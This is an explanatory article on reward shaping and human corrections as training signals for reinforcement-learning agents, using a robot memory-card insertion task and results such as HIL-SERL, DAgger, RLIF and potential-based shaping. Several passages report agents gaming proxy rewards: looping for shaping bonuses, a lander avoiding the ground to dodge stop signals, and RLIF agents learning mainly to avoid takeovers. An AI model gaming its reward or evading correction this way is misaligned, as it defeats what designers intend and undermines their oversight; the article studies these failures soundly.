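# Intermediate rewards and human corrections as training signals for reinforcement-learning agents on new tasks

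## Intermediate rewards, human corrections and what a new task demands

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more of them. Designers can usually recognise success at a new task on sight, so they can set a task reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. But an unskilled agent may practise for a very long time without ever receiving the 1. Two common ways to help are to add intermediate rewards for partial progress, or to watch the agent practise and correct it when it goes wrong.

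### The memory-card task

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used their system, HIL-SERL, to train a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. Each attempt starts with the card already in the gripper. The arm has to line the card up with the narrow openings on both sides of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted.

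At each time step the agent receives the *state*, which here consists of camera images and the arm's readings of its own position. It then chooses an *action*, here a small movement and rotation of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions (or to probabilities over actions), and learning the task means changing the policy.

What the agent tries to maximise is the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards from now until the attempt ends, with later rewards counting for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

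$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

where $S_k$ and $A_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 on success. An insertion that takes 50 steps then has a return of about 0.61, and one that takes 100 steps about 0.37. So discounting favours speed, which is how Luo and colleagues explain why their arm finished tasks faster than arms trained to imitate people.

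Most algorithms in this area work by predicting returns. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. With a success-only reward, the value of a state is roughly the chance of inserting the card from there, discounted for the time it will take. Comparing Q-values within one state shows which action is better.

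### Why a reward for success alone stalls

In HIL-SERL, a classifier gives the agent a sparse reward, which it receives only when the card is inserted. To train the classifier, operators drove the arm by hand for around five minutes per task and collected about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure.

The first obstacle is exploration. If an insertion needs 20 acceptable movements in a row and a random movement is acceptable half the time, a random policy will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, it has no reward to learn from. HIL-SERL fits its Q-function to the target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state and action. If every reward so far was 0, a Q-function that equals 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly and assigns every action the same value. When Luo and colleagues trained their system on three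 tasks without demonstrations or human help, it succeeded in 0% of trials on all three.

Even after a lucky success, the agent faces the other obstacle, credit assignment. The arm made many movements before the reward arrived, and the reward does not show which of them mattered. The early alignment may have been decisive and the final push trivial, or the reverse. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They point out that long tasks make it worse because each action accounts for a smaller part of the result.

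### Intermediate rewards

An intermediate reward adds a term to the task reward at steps where the task is not yet complete. Engineers call this reward shaping when its purpose is to speed up learning. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm whose score is the negative distance between the arm and its target, so moving closer increases the reward. In the memory-card task, such a score would help with both obstacles, because random movements would produce differing rewards from the first attempt and the reward would arrive right after the movement that earned it.

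Designers can write the formula for these rewards by hand, have a language model write it as program code from a description of the task, or learn the reward from data, for instance by training a model on videos to estimate how far along a task is. A learned reward can still be a task reward, as with the HIL-SERL classifier, which gives a reward only on completion. The corresponding rewards for language models are process rewards, which score single steps of reasoning or tool use, and outcome rewards, which score only the final result.

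An intermediate reward can mislead an agent because it is only a proxy for what the designer wants. If the reward measures a card's distance from its slot, a card pressed flat against the motherboard one millimetre to the side scores very well but is useless. Ibrahim and colleagues list several versions of this problem, including deceptive rewards, which favour easy solutions, and reward hacking, where the agent exploits a loophole. Training hard on a proxy can also raise its score while the real result gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. Shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged when the added reward is the discounted change in a potential function, which gives each state a score, but a designer has to build the reward that way on purpose.

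Luo and colleagues relied on people instead of using any reward shaping, which they considered specific to each task, slow to design, and infeasible for some complex tasks.

### Corrections and neighbouring kinds of feedback

A correction is human input that responds to what the agent did and either gives it something better to do or stops the behaviour. Only the first four rows of the table are corrections, though papers often group the last three with them.

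| Human input | When the person gives it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | While the agent acts | The person's own actions for some steps, and the moment of stepping in |
| Relabelled action | After the agent has acted | The action the person would have chosen in a state the agent reached |
| Stop signal | While the agent acts | Only that this behaviour should not continue |
| Written instruction | During or after an attempt | A description in words of what to change |
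| Demonstration | Usually before training | A complete run of the task, whatever the agent does |
| Preference | After two or more attempts | Which attempt is better |
| Evaluative feedback | During or after an attempt | A score or approval |

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified corrections as instructive, because the person has to imagine a better course of action, and relative, because the person offers it in reference to something the agent did. They treat preferences, by contrast, as a kind of evaluation. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), an agent with only evaluative feedback must find good behaviour largely through its own exploration, while an agent with corrections needs less exploration and more supervision.

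Stop signals are a borderline case of correction. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, stress that a stop rules out a behaviour without specifying a replacement, which makes it about as informative as a thumbs-down. It counts as a correction here because it also changes what happens next, by making the arm stop pressing.

Corrections also vary in precision. An operator who takes over the arm supplies exact movements. In the advice methods that *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) reviews, the person gives a direction, such as "further left", but no exact value. A person can also push the robot's arm, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that methods built on such pushes assume the corrected motion is closer to what the person wants than the original. Verbal instructions are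 the least precise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that a robot can obey an instruction to stay out of the water by never moving. An arm told not to press so hard could likewise stop pressing.

Takeovers most resemble demonstrations, since a person steers the arm in both. But a takeover starts from a bad state the agent has reached, while a demonstration passes through states that a competent person reaches. This difference seems to matter a good deal for the memory card. HIL-SERL inserted the card in 48% of trials with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, and in 100% with the usual 20 to 30 demonstrations plus takeovers, after an hour and a half of training.

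### Four uses of a correction

A human takeover produces a record of the states, the person's actions in them, and the moment the person stepped in. Engineers use this record in four ways.

A human correction can be used as a label to imitate. The policy learns by supervised learning to output the person's action in the state where the person gave it. This is called interactive imitation. Its weakness is that it assumes the person's action is correct. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) relaxes this assumption by treating each correction as a set of acceptable actions, which further corrections narrow.

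*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives a reward from when a person takes over, regardless of how well the person then acts. The transition just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other transition gets 0, so the agent learns to act in ways that make takeovers rare. The motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the braking would teach the car very little, and it is better for the car to learn to avoid getting into that situation. The operator doesn't need to be skilled, but must step in more often when the agent is doing badly.

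HIL-SERL uses human takeovers as data that guides exploration. It keeps one store of experience for demonstrations and another for practice, and draws equally from both at each update. Takeovers go into both stores and the agent's own movements only into the practice store, so the algorithm samples the human segments more often than their number would suggest. It doesn't have to copy these segments, and learns their value from the success reward. They help mainly by bringing the arm to places where success happens. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the Q-function overestimate values early in training.

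**As evidence about the intended reward.** Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing among options, with better options exponentially more likely:

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

Here $c^*$ is the person's choice, $\psi$ translates a choice into robot behaviour, $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the arm is forcing a tilted card, the person can either stop it or do nothing, and $\beta$ is 1. The robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. If damage to the board matters, stopping earns 2 more reward than continuing, and the person would press stop with probability 0.88. If only insertion matters, continuing earns 2 more, and the person would press stop with probability 0.12. After a stop, the robot's belief that damage matters rises from 0.5 to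 0.88. The calculation depends on guessing correctly which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

One event can serve several of these purposes. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a scheme in which an overseer blocks a dangerous action and supplies a replacement, and the agent also receives a negative reward.

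Using a correction as a reward also blurs the distinction between the two signals. A −1 that arrives mid-attempt, alongside a reward for success, is an intermediate reward except that a person generates it live. As with other proxies, an agent can optimize it without doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained purely to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. *GAINS* (2026) reports a similar result for a cabinet-opening task. For the first 3,000 steps, RLIF trained on takeovers alone matched a version that also received success rewards and safety penalties. It then deteriorated rapidly as it learned mainly to avoid takeovers.

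Like a correction, a hand-written reward function can be treated as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. Jeon and colleagues do this by treating the reward function as one more human choice.

### Costs, and what a fair comparison holds equal

Intermediate rewards take effort to design, mostly before training, though the designer has to start again if the agent finds a loophole. Once written, a reward function can score a million steps with almost no extra human effort. Corrections require a person's attention for as long as training runs. Metz and colleagues note that feedback a person volunteers takes more effort than feedback a system requests, since the person must also look for the right moment to give it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own and recorded an average human intervention rate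 of 54%, from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel. Their automated alternative cut the average to 0.77%. Preparation replaces some of the intervention effort, because one of its two automated helpers follows a recorded demonstration and the other runs a program structured around the particular task.

So a comparison between the signals can easily favour one side by accident. Four things need to be equal, or at least reported.

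*Human hours* should include writing and debugging rewards, recording demonstrations, resetting the scene and watching. Intervention rates undercount these hours because an operator who watches for an hour and steers for one minute has still spent the hour. The 48% and 100% results for the memory card have this problem. At about ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take a little over half an hour of steering, compared with an hour and a half of human-supervised training.

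*Environment steps* matter because practice is easier in a simulator than on a robot, so an agent with a shaped reward can look better just because it practised longer. *Prior demonstrations* matter because they solve part of the exploration problem before the agent receives either signal.

*Knowledge of the task* is the hardest to equalise. A distance reward requires someone who knows where the slot is and a sensor that can measure the distance to it. A takeover requires an operator who can insert the card, while RLIF requires only one who can tell that the insertion is going badly. When Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with interactive imitation, they matched the demonstrations and the number of attempts, and aimed for a comparable number of takeovers. Interactive imitation inserted the card in 29% of trials and HIL-SERL in 100%, but only HIL-SERL learned from the success classifier.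 The experiment is good evidence that corrections are more useful combined with a task reward than as labels alone. Neither method received a reward for partial progress, so the experiment does not show how a well-shaped reward would have done.

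## What theory guarantees about intermediate rewards

An agent walks along a corridor towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while all other steps earn 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the goal but no penalty for steps away from it.

When the agent is one step from the goal, finishing earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. But the agent could also step back, step forward again, and repeat this for ever. It would then earn 0.5 on every second step, which is worth

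$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^3 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.37$$

So the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles.

### Potential-based shaping

The obvious fix is to charge for steps away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form the bonuses and charges should take. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

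$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem is that any policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal under the task reward alone, and vice versa.

A natural potential for the corridor is −0.5 times the distance to the goal. The goal has potential 0, the state next to it −0.5, and the state after that −1. Finishing from one step away earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, as before. But stepping back now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.5 = −0.4, and returning earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.55. Oscillating for ever is worth only 0.5 in total.

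| Behaviour from one step away | Task reward only | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Step back once, then finish | 0.81 | 1.665 | 1.31 |
| Oscillate for ever | 0 | 2.37 | 0.5 |

The naive bonus reverses the order of the three behaviours, while the potential adds exactly 0.5 to each, so their order stays the same.

To see why this always happens, add up the shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, discounting each one. The sum begins

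$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \dots$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it enters $s_1$ and loses the same amount when it leaves. Every state in the middle of the path cancels in this way, and after $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. In the corridor, this term is 0.5.

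Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that this holds for every policy, not just the best one. For any policy $\pi$, shaping changes the Q-function to $Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. A loop can still earn shaping reward, although the agent cannot do better overall by looping. The round trip in the corridor, for example, earns −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.095. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses this point because people sometimes misstate the theorem as saying that loops earn no shaping reward.

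The theorem also has a converse. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any change to the reward other than adding a potential difference or rescaling by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal, "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Any other kind of bonus will mislead the agent in some environment, but it may be harmless in the designer's own task. For instance, the naive bonus would do no damage if the agent in the corridor could not step back.

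### Attempts that end and potentials that change

Most practice attempts are finite, ending at a goal or a time limit. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that such endings can break the guarantee. If an attempt ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the total shaping reward, and it depends on where the agent ended up.

In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a potential of 0 in the current state, the total reward is 100 + 9 = 109 for the first and 900 for the second. The agent wrongly chooses the second for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

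Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit. Suppose the potential in the memory-card task rises as the card gets closer to its slot. An arm that runs out of time beside the slot would otherwise keep the credit for getting there, but this rule subtracts that credit on the last step. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the states just before the end can have the same mismatch in potential.

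The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions, which come from a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. Each reward must use the current potential for the state the agent leaves and the next version for the state it enters:

$$F_k(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The middle terms then cancel as before. This matters for progress rewards learned from data, because engineers may want to retrain them as the agent improves.

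Many algorithms, including HIL-SERL, store old transitions and learn from them repeatedly, which complicates the guarantee. If the engineer updates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old value for the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. Updating both restores the standard form, but each revision then slightly changes the reward the agent has to learn. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem does not establish how well a learning algorithm handles these changes. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the theorem applies only to a larger problem whose states include those estimates, not to the original task.

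### Advice about actions

People often want to give advice about actions, such as "press down now", rather than scores for states. A potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that depends on both the state and the action can express this advice. However, shaping with it lowers each Q-value by $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions in the same state and so can change which action looks best. To correct for this, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before choosing an action.

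In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that seemed to avoid this problem. It accepts any advice in the form of a reward $R^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ and learns a potential from it, moving $\Phi(s,a)$ towards $-R^{\text{adv}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$ at each step. Once $\Phi$ has settled, rearranging this gives

$$\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$$

So the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice. This gives us reason to doubt that the method always preserves the best policy, because if it did, any bonus would be safe, including the naive one in the corridor.

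Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the original proof. The proof assumed that shaping lowers the Q-values by the initial potential $\Phi_0$, which would have no effect if every potential started at zero. Shaping actually lowers them by the current potential $\Phi_t$, which changes during training to reflect the advice.

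They confirmed this on a four-square grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser who rewarded moves away from it. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding $\Phi_t$ back before each choice fixed that. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The potential had kept growing more negative since the agent received its earlier shaping rewards, so adding back the latest value overcorrected and discouraged the recommended moves.

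Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-function from the task reward, learns $\Phi$ separately from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the best route despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, the speed of fading was tuned to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached 0 after 5 episodes for bad advice and after 50 for good advice. To choose this speed for a new task, someone would have to guess how good the advice is.

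Fading can also remove the intermediate reward too soon. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PIES, a fading method, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which faded to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well early on, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

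Methods that give the agent a bonus and deduct it later did worse in tests than the same bonus with no guarantee. One method deducts the whole bonus at the end of the episode. To offset discounting, it has to divide the final deduction by $\gamma^{N-1}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, this makes the deduction about 23,000 times larger, and agents trained this way never scored a point.

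Forbes and colleagues' alternative changes the bonus only where it would alter the ranking of actions. It uses the agent's value estimates to compare each action with the current policy under the task reward. The method lowers the bonus just enough to keep a worse action from looking as good or better, and raises it when an action that is at least as good would otherwise look worse. They proved that this preserves the best policies even though it is not potential-based, assuming that training doesn't settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. In practice, the method also relies on learned value estimates, which are poor early in training. A version that phased in the correction gradually scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus.

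### When shaping speeds up learning

A potential that is zero everywhere satisfies the theorem and helps nobody. What makes a potential useful is a separate question.

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as starting every $Q(s,a)$ at $\Phi(s)$ and using the task reward alone. The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, so agents that pick the action with the highest Q-value (apart from occasional random moves) behave identically. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the values of states, which saves the agent some learning if it is good but gives it errors to unlearn if it is bad.

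The best choice of $\Phi$ is the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return from each state under the best policy. With $\Phi = V^*$, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has a lower one, so the agent can choose the best action by considering only the immediate expected reward. If the agent is rewarded only for success and there is no discounting, $V^*$ is the highest achievable probability of success. Some process rewards for language models are based on the same idea.

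Designers don't know $V^*$ for a new task, but they can sometimes estimate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the expected number of steps to get there. When the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the potential on an estimate of the total number of steps multiplied by the approximate share of the task left. For both potentials, the designer has to know where the goal is and roughly how long it takes to reach.

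Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved how much an approximate value function $\tilde V$ can help. Their main assumption is that

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

for some number $\beta \ge 1$. So $\beta\tilde V$ may overestimate what a state is worth but never underestimates it. They also assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, that the number of states is finite, that the agent can't reach the same state at two different time steps, and that the algorithm already knows the reward function.

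They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to actions it has rarely tried and acts as if the resulting high estimates were true. They scaled the bonus by $\tilde V$, so that unpromising states attract less exploration, and capped every value estimate at $\beta\tilde V$.

The cap $\beta \tilde V$ lets the agent ignore parts of the environment. Suppose turning right at a junction is worth 0.8, and $\tilde V$ is 0.3 for the corridor on the left. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the left corridor can be worth at most 0.45, so the agent can abandon it after a few visits without exploring what lies beyond. If $\beta$ is 3, the cap is 0.9, so the left corridor might be better and the agent has to keep exploring it.

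Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total shortfall in expected return compared with the best policy over $T$ attempts. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the first term, their bound has the form

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T} \;+\; C \log T$$

Here $H$ is the length of an attempt, $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\tilde V$, and $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the shaping cannot rule out. Without shaping, the square root contains all the states, so ruling out 99% of them would alone make the first term ten times smaller. $C$ accounts for the effort of ruling states out, and is larger when $\beta$ is large or when the bad actions are nearly as good as the best one.

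The maze experiments are consistent with this analysis. Shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor, with the goal at one end and nothing useful at the other. It helped much less when the agent started at one end of a single corridor, because there was no wrong half to rule out. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonus. Moderate errors in $\tilde V$ made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

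This is good evidence about how shaping can reduce exploration, but weaker evidence about how much a designer will gain on a new task. Gupta and colleagues made $\tilde V$ by adding random errors to the true $V^*$, which requires having already solved the maze. Also, their bound is for a modified algorithm that uses $\tilde V$ in bonuses and caps, so it doesn't directly apply to an ordinary algorithm that receives $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as extra reward.

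### Offsets and scale

Suppose the designer adds 10 to every potential in the corridor except the goal's. Under the theorem, the old and new potentials are equivalent. From one step away, finishing earns −8.5 with the new potentials and oscillating for ever is worth −9.5, so finishing is still better by 1. But a step towards the goal from two steps away earns −0.45 instead of 0.55, so an agent whose Q-values all start at 0 will at first learn to rate good moves as bad.

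Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect. If every Q-value starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first update raises an action's value only when its shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. The designer can therefore choose an offset so that moves to a higher potential tend to land above this threshold and other moves below it. For a task that gives reward $r$ on ordinary steps, they add

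$$\frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

to the potential of every state except those where an attempt ends.

The choice of offset had a large effect in the experiments. On a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched the initial Q-values, even though the potential was a perfect guide to the goal. The offset also mattered with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the offsets tested produced agents that solved the task reliably.

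Even a matching offset can make learning unreliable. When the grid instead gave a reward of $-1$ per step, some runs learned very quickly and others failed completely. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and Q-values starting at 0, the formula lowers every potential by 20. Because the potential has to return to zero when an attempt ends, the agent gets that 20 back even if it only ran out of time. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier attempt had timed out. In theory they would eventually have found the goal, but they did not find it within the training budget.

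The designer can't solve the problem by making the potential larger. When the agent enters the goal, it earns the goal's reward minus the potential of the state it leaves. If that potential is too high, reaching the goal looks like a loss to the agent at first. Müller and Kudenko calculate that when the goal is worth 1 and other steps earn 0, the potentials can differ by at most 1 without misleading the agent at the end of an attempt.

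Small changes in potential can also produce rewards with the wrong sign. In the original corridor, an agent 20 steps from the goal has a potential of −10. Stepping towards the goal gives a reward of 1.45, but stepping away still gives 0.55 because discounting shrinks the negative potential of the next state. Stepping away is rewarded anywhere more than nine steps from the goal. Potentials that grow exponentially reduce the problem, and Müller and Kudenko used them in all their main experiments.

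### A poor potential or a wrong task reward

The memory-card task shows how a reasonable-looking potential can slow learning. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the card's distance from its final position. When the card is stuck just beside the slot, the arm has to lift it before trying again. Lifting lowers the potential, so the arm immediately receives a penalty for the correct move. The theorem guarantees that inserting the card yields more reward in the end, but an arm that has never inserted one has no experience of this and may not gain any in only a few hours of practice.

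Many intermediate rewards lack this guarantee. Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on carefully designed rewards that could change the best policy. One example is a reward at every step equal to the negative distance from the target. Its total depends on how long the arm spends at each distance, whereas a potential-based reward depends on changes in distance.

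The theorem also takes the task reward as given. If the success classifier accepts half-inserted cards, leaving a card half inserted is an optimal policy and remains one under any potential, so a good potential would only help the arm learn that policy sooner.

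## What theory guarantees about learning from corrections

The shaping theorem assumes that the task reward is correct. Results about corrections instead make assumptions about the person giving them. Some assume that the person acts well, while others assume only that the person notices when the agent is acting badly.

### Copying the person's actions

Suppose an agent has learned from demonstrations and picks the expert's action 99% of the time in the states the expert visits. Over 100 steps, it might seem that the agent will make about one mistake. But an expert who never goes wrong never demonstrates how to recover. If the agent's first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the attempt, the expected number of bad steps is

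$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{\,t}\right)\approx 37$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. If $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\varepsilon$ is how often the agent disagrees with the expert in the expert's own states, then

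$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost could be as high as 100, so the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step. The bound contains $T^2$ because the agent has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. No proof can remove this quadratic growth in general, because the extra cost does grow quadratically in some tasks.

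Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a first policy on demonstrations and lets that policy act. The expert then labels each state the agent reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

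plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the remaining disagreement in states that the agents themselves reached. The new term, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When $u$ is 1, the main term falls from 100 to 1.

To prove this, Ross and colleagues imagine the agent acting for some number of steps and then handing over to the expert. Delaying the handover by one step matters only if the agent and expert disagree at that step. They disagree with average probability $\varepsilon$, and each disagreement worsens the result by at most $u$, so $T$ such delays worsen it by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

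The improvement therefore depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. If the memory card sits crooked beside its slot, an expert can lift it and try again within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the arm has dropped the card out of reach, even an expert will fail, and $u$ can be close to $T$, in which case the bound is no better than before.

Because $J(\pi^*)$ is on the right-hand side, DAgger's guarantee limits how much worse the agent can be than the person who corrects it. If that person inserts the card clumsily, an agent that imitates them perfectly will be clumsy too, so the guarantee is useful only when the corrector is close to optimal.

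Human experts also find it hard in practice to give DAgger good labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by reacting to how the vehicle responds, and it doesn't respond when their actions are only recorded as labels. DAgger can carry out the expert's action on randomly chosen steps, but then the controls seem to lag and drivers may overcorrect. In the human-gated version, the driver takes over when the agent gets into trouble, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. The agent trains on the driver's actions during these recoveries and on the initial demonstrations.

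Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each method started with 10,000 labelled actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated agent learned faster and more steadily, while ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the driver's actions were carried out less often. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated agent had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

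Human gating also makes the theorem less directly applicable. The bound requires low error in all the states the agent reaches, but this version collects no labels where the driver sees no reason to step in. This version also requires a driver who can spot danger and react in time.

### Learning from the moment of a takeover

The timing of a takeover is itself informative. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks at once and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. They recorded this doubt whenever the driver took over and averaged the last quarter of the records to get a threshold. In simulation, an agent that started with doubt above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of one that started below it.

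RLIF, the method that gives −1 to the transition just before a takeover and 0 to every other transition, learns from this timing. Its training loop resembles DAgger's. A person watches the agent and takes over when necessary, and the algorithm adds the new data to the old and trains again. Unlike DAgger, RLIF trains by reinforcement learning on every transition, including those where nobody intervened. The person's actions are useful experience, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

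To analyse this, Luo and colleagues separate how a person steers from how well the person judges. The steering policy has value $V^{\text{exp}}$. The judgement comes from the Q-function of a reference policy with value $V^{\text{ref}}$, which may be better than the person's own steering. The person usually takes over when, by this Q-function, their own action beats the agent's by more than a margin $\delta$, and rarely does so otherwise. If $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\tilde V$ is the value of the learned policy, the two bounds are

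$$\text{DAgger:}\quad V^* - \tilde V \;\le\; \left(V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right) + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$$\text{RLIF:}\quad V^* - \tilde V \;\le\; \min\left(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right) + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

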